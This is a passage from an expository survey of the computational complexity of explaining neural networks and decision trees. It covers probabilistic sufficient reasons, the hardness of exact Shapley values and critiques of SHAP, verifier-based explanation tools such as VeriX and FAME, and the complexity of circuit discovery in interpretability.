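Barceló and colleagues also show that no such algorithm exists for networks, under standard assumptions. As with the maximum output, this is because we could use such an estimate to tell whether the true count is 0, and so whether the formula is satisfiable.

### Reasons that usually hold

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues ask whether fixing at most k input features keeps a Boolean circuit's output unchanged with probability at least δ. They prove that this problem is NP^PP-complete for any δ that is at least ½ and below 1. Every yes answer to a problem in this class has a certificate that a program could check quickly if it got instant answers to counting questions. By Toda's theorem, NP^PP contains Sigma-2, so asking for 95% instead of 100% makes the exact problem no easier in the worst case, and probably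 harder. Bassan and colleagues prove the same hardness for ReLU networks with discrete or continuous inputs.

The proof starts from a problem about a formula whose variables fall into two groups. The problem is to decide whether the first group can be given values that make the formula true for more than half of the assignments to the second. In an explanation, one can choose which features to fix, but not their values. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each variable in the first group two copies, one with the current value 0 and one with the current value 1. Fixing the first copy stands for choosing 0, and fixing the second stands for choosing 1.

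The copy left free is random, so it may disagree with the fixed one. When any pair disagrees, an extra coin-toss feature decides whether to reverse the circuit's answer. This makes the output 1 exactly half the time, so disagreements don't affect whether the overall probability is above or below ½. Suppose the first group has one variable, and its chosen value makes the formula true for ¾ of the remaining assignments. The copies agree half the time, so the output is 1 with probability ½ · ¾ + ½ · ½ = 5/8. If the formula were true for only ¼ of them, the probability would be 3/8. Further steps raise the threshold from ½ to δ and ensure that fixing other features gives no advantage.

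### What sampling buys

To estimate the probability for one set of features, a program can draw random completions, run the network on each and report the share that keep the label. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share from n samples is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). About 26,500 samples are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. As with randomized smoothing, the number of samples doesn't depend on the network's size.

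Sampling can't settle whether the probability is at least 95% when the true value is extremely close to 95%. Few people would care about the answer in such a case, so Wäldchen and colleagues define a version of the problem with a gap γ. The answer must be yes if some set of k features reaches a probability of δ, and no if none reaches δ − γ. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. With δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.02, a program can replace the counting oracle with sampling, accepting a set if at least 94% of the samples keep the label.

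Sampling does not reduce the number of sets to test. There are 17 trillion sets of ten features out of 100. About 180,000 samples per set would be enough to be 99% confident that *all* the estimates are within 0.01 of the true probabilities, but no one can test that many sets.

A cleverer search can't guarantee a set close in size to the smallest one either. Wäldchen and colleagues show this by constructing a circuit from a logical formula. For a formula with 20 variables, the circuit could have nine copies of each variable and a million padding features. Every feature is 1 at the given input. A variable counts as true if all nine of its copies are 1, and the circuit outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all the padding features are 1.

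If the formula has a satisfying assignment, fixing the copies of its true variables is enough, and this takes at most 180 features. Any other variable comes out true only if its nine random bits are all 1, which has a probability of 1 in 512. There are at most 20 such variables, so the formula is true at least 96% of the time. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, only the padding can produce a 1, and leaving a single padding feature free lowers the probability to ½ or less. The smallest 95% reason therefore has either at most 180 features or at least a million. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 5,000 of the smallest size would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

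Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for circuits with d features can guarantee an approximation factor of d^(1−α) for any α > 0, even with the probability gap. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result and that people regularly solve NP-hard optimisation problems in practice.

Sampling also misses rare events. If all 26,500 samples keep the label, we can be 99% confident that fewer than about 1 in 5,750 completions change it. With 50 free Boolean features, almost 200 billion completions could still have the other label. An attacker needs only one of them, though they may not matter to a rejected applicant who wants to know what mostly drove the decision.

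### Decision trees lose an easy problem

Since counting is easy for decision trees, any remaining hardness must come from the search. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, prove that finding a smallest reason that holds with probability δ is NP-hard for trees, whatever the value of δ, as was already true of exact reasons. Even a subset-minimal reason is hard to find when δ is part of the input, whereas for exact reasons one can remove features until no more can be removed.

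This removal method fails because fixing more features can lower the probability. Consider a tree with three features that outputs 0 if exactly two of them are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. At (1,1,1) the output is 1. With no features fixed, the output is 1 for five of the eight completions. With one or two features fixed at 1, it is 1 for half of the remaining completions. If the threshold is 5/8, only the full set of features and the empty set meet it. A program that starts with all three features and tries removing one at a time therefore stops at the full set and never reaches the empty set.

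Arenas and colleagues also find kinds of trees that avoid the problem. Subset-minimal reasons are easy to find in monotone trees, where raising a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Both kinds of reason are easy to find in trees where each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. For other trees, they report that satisfiability solvers can handle practical instances.

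### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in game theory in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are the features. For each set S of features, let v(S) be the expected output when the features in S keep their present values and the others are random. The score of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

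where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The factorials are easier to understand as random orders. Suppose we fix the features one after another in a random order. The score of a feature is the average change in the expected output at the moment we fix it.

For the example network at (0,0,0), the expected output starts at 5/8 and ends at 0. The table gives the change each feature causes in each of the six orders.

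| Order of fixing | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | −1/8 | −1/2 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | −1/8 | −1/2 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | −1/4 | −3/8 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0 | −3/8 | −1/4 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 0 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1/12 | −11/24 | −1/12 |

The scores add up to −5/8, the difference between the actual output and the average output. Features that play the same role get the same score, as x₁ and x₃ do here. A feature that never affects the output gets 0. If two models are added together, a feature's score for the result is the sum of its scores for the two models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that no other scoring method has all four properties.

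The scores depend on how the missing features are given values. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three versions in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. Baseline scores use preset replacement values, as baseline sufficient reasons do. Interventional scores use values drawn from a distribution, ignoring the fixed features. Conditional scores use values drawn only from cases that match the fixed features. The last two versions give the same scores if the features are independent.

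If the features are not independent, conditional Shapley scores can be nonzero for a feature that the model does not use. Suppose two features are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the model outputs the first one. At (1,1), fixing either feature determines the other, so each gets a conditional score of ¼. The interventional scores are ½ for the first feature and 0 for the second.

### Why exact scores are hard

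The sum of the three scores in the table is enough to work out that 5/8 of all inputs have output 1. A fast program for exact Shapley values would therefore give a fast way to count the satisfying assignments of any 3-SAT formula, once the formula is translated into a network. Marzouk and colleagues use the same identity to prove hardness for recurrent ReLU networks, which process a sequence one item at a time.

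For baseline scores, computing v(S) takes a single run of the network, with no averaging over completions. The scores are still hard to compute because there are 2ⁿ sets. Marzouk and colleagues prove this for decision trees that vote on a label, and the same idea works for ReLU networks. We add a switch feature to a formula, so that the model outputs 1 only if the switch is 1 and the formula is true. The input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so each set of fixed features represents the assignment that makes exactly those variables true. Turning on the switch raises the output if that assignment satisfies the formula and changes nothing otherwise, so the switch has a positive score exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

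Estimating a Shapley score takes much less computation than finding it exactly. A program can draw a random order of the features and a random completion, run the network just before and just after fixing the feature, and record the difference. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 106,000 such pairs of runs give an interventional score to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many features there are. The inapproximability result for short probabilistic reasons has no counterpart here, because the program doesn't search over sets of features. But if 1,000 features share a total of 1, the average score is 0.001, and an error of 0.01 is ten times that. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many runs, or about two billion per feature.

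### Models with fast exact scores

For a linear regression model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times the difference between its current value and its average. A linear classifier adds only a threshold, which reduces the output to a label, but computing its exact scores would again solve the knapsack counting problem.

Shapley values are easy to compute for trees because we can treat each leaf separately. In the example tree at (0,0,0) with the baseline (1,1,1), each feature switches from 1 to 0 when we fix it. The leaf for x₂ = 1 has output 1, and we leave it as soon as we fix x₂, so it contributes −1 to that feature. The other leaf with output 1 requires x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₃ = 1. We reach it by fixing x₂ before both of the others, which happens in a third of all orders, so it contributes ⅓ to x₂. We then leave it by fixing x₁ or x₃, whichever comes next, so it contributes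 −1/6 to each. The scores are −⅔ for x₂ and −1/6 for each of the others. The same reasoning works for a leaf of any depth, and the number of leaves is at most the size of the tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm, also exploits the paths of the tree in this way.

Averaging baseline scores over the rows of a dataset gives interventional scores. Marzouk and colleagues extend this to hidden Markov models, which describe dependence between features using a hidden state that changes from one feature to the next. The table summarises their results and earlier ones.

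| Model | Baseline or interventional | Conditional, features independent | Conditional, features dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, sums of trees, linear regression | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard or harder |
| Trees that vote on a label | NP-hard or harder | #P-hard | NP-hard or harder |
| Neural networks | NP-hard or harder | NP-hard | NP-hard or harder |

Shapley values are easy to compute for a sum of trees because each tree's values can be computed separately and added. A majority vote is not a sum, so engineers who need exact Shapley values are better off averaging the trees' numerical outputs than counting votes.

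Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, go beyond trees and linear models to tensor trains. A tensor train represents a function of n features as a chain of n small matrices, where each matrix depends on one feature. For the example network, the chain is

[1, x₁] · [[x₂, 0], [0, 1 − x₂]] · [1, x₃]ᵀ = x₂ + (1 − x₂)x₁x₃.

To add up the outputs over all eight inputs, we first sum each matrix over its two possible values. This gives [2, 1], the identity matrix and [2, 1]ᵀ, whose product is 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5. With 100 features, the same method takes 100 small sums and 99 products instead of 2^100 runs. The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the number of fixed features, so another chain can keep track of them. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz show that exact scores for tensor trains can be computed in polynomial time, and that with many parallel processors the time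 grows only as a power of log n.

Binarized neural networks, whose weights and unit outputs are all +1 or −1, can be translated into tensor trains. Computing exact scores for these networks is hard even with one hidden layer, but takes polynomial time for any fixed width. Each unit counts how many of its inputs match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. If no threshold exceeds R and no layer has more than W units, the running time is about R^W times a polynomial. Four units per layer and thresholds of 10 therefore give a factor of about 10,000, however deep the network is. Verification stays NP-complete with only four units per layer in ordinary ReLU networks, whose units can pass on numbers with arbitrarily many digits instead of a single bit.

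### Can the scores mislead?

SHAP, a software tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, has made Shapley values the best-known way to score features. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue that even exact Shapley values can point people to the wrong features. In one example, the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −½ if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1.

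At (1,1), fixing x₁ guarantees the output, and changing x₂ alone does not change it. Yet x₁ gets a score of 0 and x₂ gets ¼. The average output is ¾. Fixing x₁ first raises it by ¼, to 1. Fixing x₂ first raises it to 5/4, and fixing x₁ then lowers it by ¼, so the two effects of x₁ cancel out.

The critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient reason. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones by Shapley value in Boolean functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar examples with continuous functions, so the problem isn't limited to models whose output jumps. These results don't establish how often the problem occurs in trained models.

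One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds by questioning what a score of 0 for a decisive feature could mean without misleading people. It also cites an earlier interpretation of the scores, according to which a feature without influence gets 0. But *Null importance* (2026) points out that although a feature with no effect gets a causal Shapley value of 0, a score of 0 does not imply that the feature has no effect, because its contributions can cancel. In the example, x₂ does affect the model, but not while x₁ = 1.

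The calculation is therefore right, but it is a mistake to read the score as showing which features secured this output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that the game-theoretic problem that Shapley values solve does not match the uses people propose for them. Some users of SHAP defend it by pointing to its role in scientific discoveries and its tens of thousands of citations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour. Even if a tool helps a scientist find a promising hypothesis, it can be unsuitable for telling an applicant why a bank refused a loan.

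The critics object to the choice of v, not to Shapley values as such. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes a new v(S) that is 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. With this v, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the three-input network at (0,0,0), x₂ gets ⅔ and the others get 1/6 each.

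The drawback is that each v(S) now depends on a yes-or-no question about every completion instead of an average, and answering that question is coNP-complete for a ReLU network. Sampling random orders still gives good estimates, but every step requires a verifier. For complex models, the critics' tool nuSHAP avoids the verifier by checking each set only against a recorded sample of inputs.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five features that nuSHAP and SHAP each ranked highest, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 and 0.70 for two decision trees, between 0.05 and 0.53 for eight other models of tabular data, and 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They describe these results as showing essentially no correlation, which is fair for the network but not for the trees. For the digits, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per image and SHAP took 281.

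Low overlap shows that the two tools give different results, but it doesn't show that nuSHAP's are correct. nuSHAP's guarantee covers only the sampled inputs. If no other image in the sample has the same values for a given set of pixels, that set automatically counts as sufficient, even though a verifier might immediately find a counterexample outside the sample.

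## Which explanations with guarantees can be computed today?

Computing a smallest sufficient reason is infeasible for most neural networks, so tools that guarantee their explanations usually compute a subset-minimal one instead. Removing any feature from a subset-minimal reason makes it insufficient, but it may still be much larger than the smallest one. Finding it takes only one verifier call per feature.

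### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard method, the deletion algorithm, starts with every feature fixed, which trivially guarantees the output. It then frees one feature at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the remaining fixed features still guarantee the output. If they do, the feature stays free. If they don't, the algorithm fixes it again.

At the input (1,1,1), the example network (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) outputs 1. Two orders of the features give two different reasons:

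| Order | First test | Second test | Third test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ can be free | x₂ must stay: (0,0,1) gives 0 | x₃ can be free | {x₂} |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | x₂ can be free | x₁ must stay: (0,0,1) gives 0 | x₃ must stay: (1,0,0) gives 0 | {x₁, x₃} |

The gap can be far wider. One example is the vertex-cover network for a hub joined to 99 outer nodes, at the input where every feature is 1. If the algorithm frees the hub first, it has to keep all 99 outer nodes, but if it starts with the outer nodes, it keeps only the hub.

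One pass is enough because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added. A feature that had to stay fixed early in the run therefore still has to stay fixed later, when fewer other features are fixed.

Trying every order is impractical because a single input with n features can have about 2ⁿ/√n subset-minimal reasons, as *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows. For example, a classifier that outputs 1 when at least ten of its 20 features are 1 has 184,756 of them at the all-ones input. Many tools therefore start with the features that seem to affect the output least. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) objects that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

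### Fewer calls, or cheaper ones

An image from the MNIST set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so the deletion algorithm needs 784 verifier calls to explain one digit. The calls also get harder as more pixels become free. Most tools for images make the calls easier by limiting the change in each free pixel's value to at most ε.

VeriX (Wu et al., 2023) runs the deletion algorithm with the verifier Marabou. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free half of the remaining features at once and splits the batch only if the check fails. This gives the same result as one-by-one deletion with fewer verifier calls. A tool can't simply free every feature that passes the check on its own. In the example network at (1,1,1), each of the three features can be freed alone, but freeing x₁ and x₂ together breaks the guarantee.

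Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, instead reduce the computation in each call by merging hidden units that behave alike. The resulting smaller network outputs a range for each label that always contains the original network's score. If a set of features is a sufficient reason for the small network, it is one for the original too. If the check fails, they run the small network's counterexample through the original. If the label changes there too, the feature being tested must stay fixed. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so they split some of the merged units and try again.

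The toy network has three inputs, three hidden units and two labels. With the second and third inputs fixed, the original network's scores lie between 15 and 22 for the first label and between 46 and 55 for the second. Merging all three hidden units widens these ranges to 12–28 and 31–59, which still don't overlap, so the second label always scores higher. With only the third input fixed, the merged network's ranges are 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap, so they don't guarantee either label. Splitting one unit off again narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55, which no longer overlap, so the third input alone is a sufficient reason for the second label.

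On MNIST, this reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds. The average fell from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10's small photographs, and from six and a half hours to under three hours on GTSRB's traffic signs.

If the verifier times out on a feature, the algorithm can keep that feature fixed. The reason is still sufficient, because the algorithm frees a feature only after a proof, but it may no longer be minimal. The same is true if the whole run is stopped early, since untested features stay in the reason. With 100 seconds per digit, ordinary deletion still had 409 pixels fixed on average, and the version with merged units had 204. With 10,000 seconds per traffic sign, the averages were 502 and 231.

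Methods that estimate sufficiency by sampling can leave out features that matter, which is a more dangerous error than including unnecessary ones. Anchors, a popular sampling method, took about half a second per MNIST digit, but only 25% of its reasons were provably sufficient, and only 3% were on CIFAR-10. SIS, another sampling method, did no better and took longer on MNIST than the method with proofs.

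### Freeing many features at once

FAME avoids choosing a feature order in advance by using the linear bounds that a fast verifier computes anyway. For the example network near (0,0,0), the score is at most x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3/2. If each input can move by up to 0.4, x₁ and x₃ can each raise this bound by 0.4, and x₂ can raise it by 0.8. The label cannot change while the total increase stays below 1.5. All three features together can raise the bound by 1.6, but any two raise it by at most 1.2, so a single calculation frees two features.

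With more than two labels, each rival label has its own budget. Finding the largest set of features that respects every budget is NP-hard, so FAME picks features greedily. In one round, the greedy choice left at most about nine more features fixed, on average, than the best possible choice. FAME then recomputes the bounds to account for the freed features and repeats. To keep the bounds tight, it assumes in each round that only a limited number of further features move, and frees no more than that number.

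The table compares the average size of sufficient reasons and the average time to compute them on an Apple M2 Pro processor, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs. The averages exclude inputs where the network is robust, because the empty set is a sufficient reason for them.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
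| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

FAME's reasons are minimal only relative to its loose bounds, so an exact verifier might free more features. In the last column, VeriX+ does this final check, removing about nine features in one case and almost none in the others. On three of the four networks, FAME's reasons are shorter than those VeriX+ finds alone, even though VeriX+'s reasons are truly subset-minimal. The difference again comes from the order in which features are processed, which makes FAME's reasons longer on the fully connected traffic-sign network.

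Even the good explanations are long. A list of 225 pixels covers more than a quarter of the image, and it guarantees the label only if the other pixels change by no more than 5% of the full range.

### Formulas instead of lists of features

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) compute explanations that are logical formulas and need not be sets of fixed features. All inputs that satisfy a given formula get the same label.

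The simplest version fixes every hidden unit in the state, active or inactive, that it has at the given input. This removes the case splits that make verification hard. At (0,0,0), both hidden units of the example network are active, and one valid explanation of the label 0 is

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ < 3/2.

The first two conditions keep the units active, and the third keeps the score negative. This formula covers inputs such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), where all three features have changed. A sufficient reason can't express such a trade-off between features, because it either fixes a feature or leaves it free to vary.

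For real networks, Kolárik and colleagues start from two contradictory statements, "the input is exactly this one" and "the network gives a different label". They use Craig interpolation to extract from the proof of the contradiction a condition on the input that is weaker than the first statement but still contradicts the second. The final explanation consists of this condition and those that keep the fixed units in their states.

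The experiments used fully connected networks with 50 units per hidden layer, with up to 14 layers for images and up to 8 for two medical datasets. Each explanation had a time limit of 10 to 15 minutes for images and 5 minutes for medical data. The earlier version of the method, which runs the solver without fixing any hidden units, never finished on heart-disease networks with more than four layers. Fixing all the units was usually the fastest option for the medical data and traffic signs, but it ran out of time on deep networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. A hybrid method did better on those networks. It finds a nearby input with another label and fixes all units except those whose state differs between the two inputs. VeriX was slower than these methods on images and slightly faster on the heart data.

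On heart-disease networks with up to four layers, every explanation that Kolárik and colleagues computed with the full network lay inside the one they got with all units fixed. Fixing the units therefore widened the explanations, though one might expect it to narrow them, presumably because linear conditions are easier to generalise. However, the formulas can take up megabytes, so a person needs another program to make sense of them, for instance one that draws how far each pixel can darken without changing the label.

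A user may also care about one particular mistake. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign, which is much more dangerous to confuse with "60 kph" than with "no passing". Their tool ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they push towards the dangerous label. A binary search then finds how many of the top features can all move by ε without that label overtaking the correct one. The search takes about ten verifier calls for 784 pixels. Other labels could still win, and the guarantee holds only if all the other features stay as they are.

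### Networks that are easier to explain

Engineers who can choose the model have better options. For neural additive models, which have a separate small network for each feature, sorting the features leads to a reason of the smallest possible size. Bassan and colleagues compare this method experimentally with ordinary deletion in two orders.

| Data | Smallest reason | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
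|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The harder problem took less time than the easier one on the first two datasets, but not on the home-equity data, where sorting the features took longer than deletion did.

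People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's curve, which means sampling it. To test sampling, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds and the reasons to about three features. But the verifier confirmed only 31% of the reasons for the credit data and 25% for the home-equity data. Most were short because the samples had missed a dip in some curve.

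Purely additive models can't represent an effect that depends on two features together, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. Refaeli and colleagues used nine tabular datasets to test models that allow such interactions only within small, separate groups of features. Their method found shorter reasons than both versions of deletion on all nine datasets and was faster than both on seven. On the home-equity data, its reasons contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for deletion, and it took 12 minutes instead of about 50.

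They also propose a stronger guarantee for interactions that don't split into groups. Suppose a free feature x₂ appears in two parts of a model. The first part outputs −2 when x₂ = 0 and 3 when x₂ = 1, and the second outputs 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the label stays positive. The stronger guarantee also requires the label to stay positive if x₂ is 0 in the first part and 1 in the second. The total is then −4, so a reason that leaves x₂ free fails. Every reason that meets the stronger guarantee is genuine, and a verifier can bound each part separately, but the reasons are sometimes longer. The method found shorter reasons than both versions of deletion on only four of the nine datasets, although it was faster on eight.

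Including interactions among more features can improve accuracy. On bicycle rental data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs of features to 93.0% with groups of four, but the method had much more trouble finishing with the larger groups.

### Training a network to give its own reasons

A self-explaining network outputs a reason along with each prediction. In Bassan and colleagues' version, sufficient subset training, a second output gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least ½ form the reason. Training runs each input through the network twice, the second time with the features in the reason fixed and the others changed. It penalises changes in the predicted label and long reasons.

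The table shows results for images and for two language tasks, film reviews (IMDB) and sentence pairs (SNLI). A reason counts as faithful if the label stayed the same under the test in the second column.

| Data | Change to the other features | Reason size | Faithful | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | attack, ε = 0.12 | 1.4% | 99% | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 | attack, ε = 0.12 | 13% | 90% | −1.96 points |
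| ImageNet | attack, ε = 0.12 | 0.5% | 81% | −4.7 points |
| IMDB | "mask" symbol | 29% | 98% | −0.89 points |
| IMDB | random words | 50% | 96% | −0.87 points |
| SNLI | "mask" symbol | 39% | 96% | −0.32 points |
| SNLI | random words | 54% | 95% | −0.61 points |

Producing a reason takes a millisecond or less because the network outputs it with the prediction, but none of these reasons comes with a proof for its input. With the mask symbol, a user can check a reason by running the network once. The reasons for images were tested with an attack, which refuted 19% of the ImageNet reasons. A stronger attack or a verifier might refute more.

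An attack may miss many unfaithful reasons. The same test rated 97.5% of Anchors' reasons for MNIST as faithful, whereas the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* confirmed only 25%. The two experiments used different networks, so the gap does not directly measure how much the attack misses. The short reasons for MNIST may be short partly because of how the network was trained. Training against attacks tends to make a network more robust, and wherever it is fully robust, even an empty reason is sufficient.

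### One reason for every input

All these explanations are local, meaning that each concerns one input. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the output for every input. If income and debts formed such a set for a bank's network, the bank could delete every other field from its application form without changing any decision.

For neural networks, finding the smallest global reason is easier than finding the smallest local one, because only one global reason is subset-minimal. Suppose that S and T are both global reasons, and that two inputs x and z agree on the features the sets share. Let a third input have x's values on S and z's values everywhere else. It agrees with x on S and with z on T, so it has the same output as both. Therefore x and z have the same output, and the shared features are a global reason. The features shared by two local reasons may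 not form a local reason. At (1,1,1), for example, {x₂} and {x₁, x₃} are both sufficient but share no feature.

The deletion algorithm therefore finds the smallest global reason whatever order it tries the features in. A feature belongs to this reason exactly when changing that feature alone flips the output at some input. A verifier can search for such an input by comparing two copies of the network, so the algorithm needs only one verifier call per feature. In the example network, each of the three features can flip the output on its own, so the global reason contains all three.

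This argument assumes that every combination of feature values is possible. If two features are always equal and the output copies them, each feature is a global reason by itself, and the two reasons share no features.

| Finding a smallest sufficient reason | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Linear classifiers | P | coNP-complete |
| ReLU networks | Sigma-2-complete | coNP-complete |

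For linear classifiers, the order is reversed, because deciding whether a feature ever matters can require solving a subset-sum problem. For example, if a classifier has weights 3, 5, 8 and 1 and outputs 1 when the total is at least 12, the last feature matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. With a threshold of 11, some of the other weights would have to add up to 10, which is impossible, so the last feature would never matter.

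A rejected applicant can't learn from a global reason what decided their case. A global reason is also often too long to be useful, because it must include even a feature that changes only one decision in a billion. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore study a less strict version based on averages.

### Why averages over inputs help

We can measure how well a set S of features determines the output by drawing an input at random, keeping its values on S and redrawing the other features. Let v(S) be the probability that the output stays the same. If the features of the example network are fair coin tosses, v is 17/32 for the empty set, 13/16 for {x₂}, 7/8 for {x₂, x₃} and 1 for all three features. The task is to find a small set S for which v(S) reaches a chosen threshold.

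A measure is monotone if adding a feature never lowers it. Grouping the inputs by their values on S shows why v is monotone for two labels. If a share p of a group has output 1, two random members have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a feature to S splits each group into smaller ones, which never lowers the average of this expression. The corresponding probability for a single input can fall when a feature becomes fixed, so deletion can stop before it reaches a minimal probabilistic reason.

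Deletion works again because v is monotone: once v falls below the threshold, removing more features can't raise it back. The method also needs to compute v quickly. This is possible for decision trees if the features are independent. It is possible for any model, including a neural network, if a fixed dataset replaces the distribution of inputs, because a program then only has to run the model on every row and compare rows. In both settings, finding a subset-minimal global reason takes polynomial time, while finding a local one is NP-hard.

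Two further properties help in finding the smallest sets. A measure is supermodular if a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller set inside it, and submodular if it adds at most as much. With independent features, v is supermodular. In the example network, x₃ adds 1/32 to the empty set, 1/16 to {x₂} and 1/8 to {x₁, x₂}. The probability that the output flips when only the features in S are redrawn is submodular. The number of elements covered in set cover is also submodular, because a new set covers fewer new elements when more are already covered. This is why a greedy method does fairly well on set cover.

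Bassan and colleagues use these properties to find global reasons whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, even for neural networks, if the dataset is fixed. For a single input, they prove under standard assumptions that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor. Computing v exactly over all Boolean inputs is still hard for networks, because it is #P-complete.

A fixed dataset makes the calculation easy partly because it contains so few inputs. Having few inputs is also a weakness, as it was for nuSHAP. If every applicant in a bank's records has a different income, income alone counts as a perfect explanation of every decision, regardless of how the network uses income.

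## Is it easier to explain a network by its internal parts?

Sufficient reasons and Shapley values explain an output in terms of input features, while mechanistic interpretability tries to explain it in terms of what happens inside the network. Much of this work is a search for circuits, which are small sets of internal units that account for a behaviour by themselves. For example, if a language model reliably closes a quotation with the right kind of mark, a handful of its components may be enough to produce that behaviour.

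To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off every unit outside it, for instance by setting its output to 0, and check whether the network's label stays the same. The three-input example network has two hidden units. At (0,0,0), both units output 1 and the score is −3/2. Switching off either unit raises the score to −1/2, which still gives the label 0, so each unit alone is a sufficient circuit for that input. Neither unit alone is sufficient for all eight inputs. Switching off the first changes the label at (0,0,1) from 0 to 1, and switching off the second does the same at (1,0,0).

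### The same quantifiers, over units

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define such searches as computational problems for ReLU networks. Let M(x) be the network's output on x, and let C(x) be the output when only the units in C remain (C must include the input and output units). Their main questions for a single input x are:

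- Sufficient circuit: is there a set C of at most k units with C(x) = M(x)?
- Ablation: is there a set of at most k units whose removal changes the output?
- Patching: given another input y, is there a set of at most k units such that giving them the activations they have on y makes the network output M(y) on x?
- Necessary circuit: is there a set of at most k units that shares a unit with every sufficient circuit?
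- Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k units from a given region of the network?
- Responding units: given two lists of inputs, are there at least k units with an activation of at least t on every input in the first list and below t on every input in the second?

In the example network at (0,0,0), the label changes only if both hidden units are ablated. Patching in activations from (0,1,0), where both units output 0, also changes the label only if both units are patched.

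A researcher can check whether a circuit is sufficient for one input by running the circuit and the network once each, so finding a small sufficient circuit is in NP. This is easier than finding a small sufficient reason, where checking a candidate means covering every completion. But a sufficient circuit guarantees less, since it may fail on other inputs. The problem is still in NP for a list of inputs, because the check takes two runs per input. Requiring the circuit to work on *all* inputs adds a universal quantifier and makes the problem Sigma-2-complete.

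| Question | One input | All inputs | Still hard when these are small | Approximate sizes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete | depth, circuit size, circuit width | arbitrarily close to the smallest |
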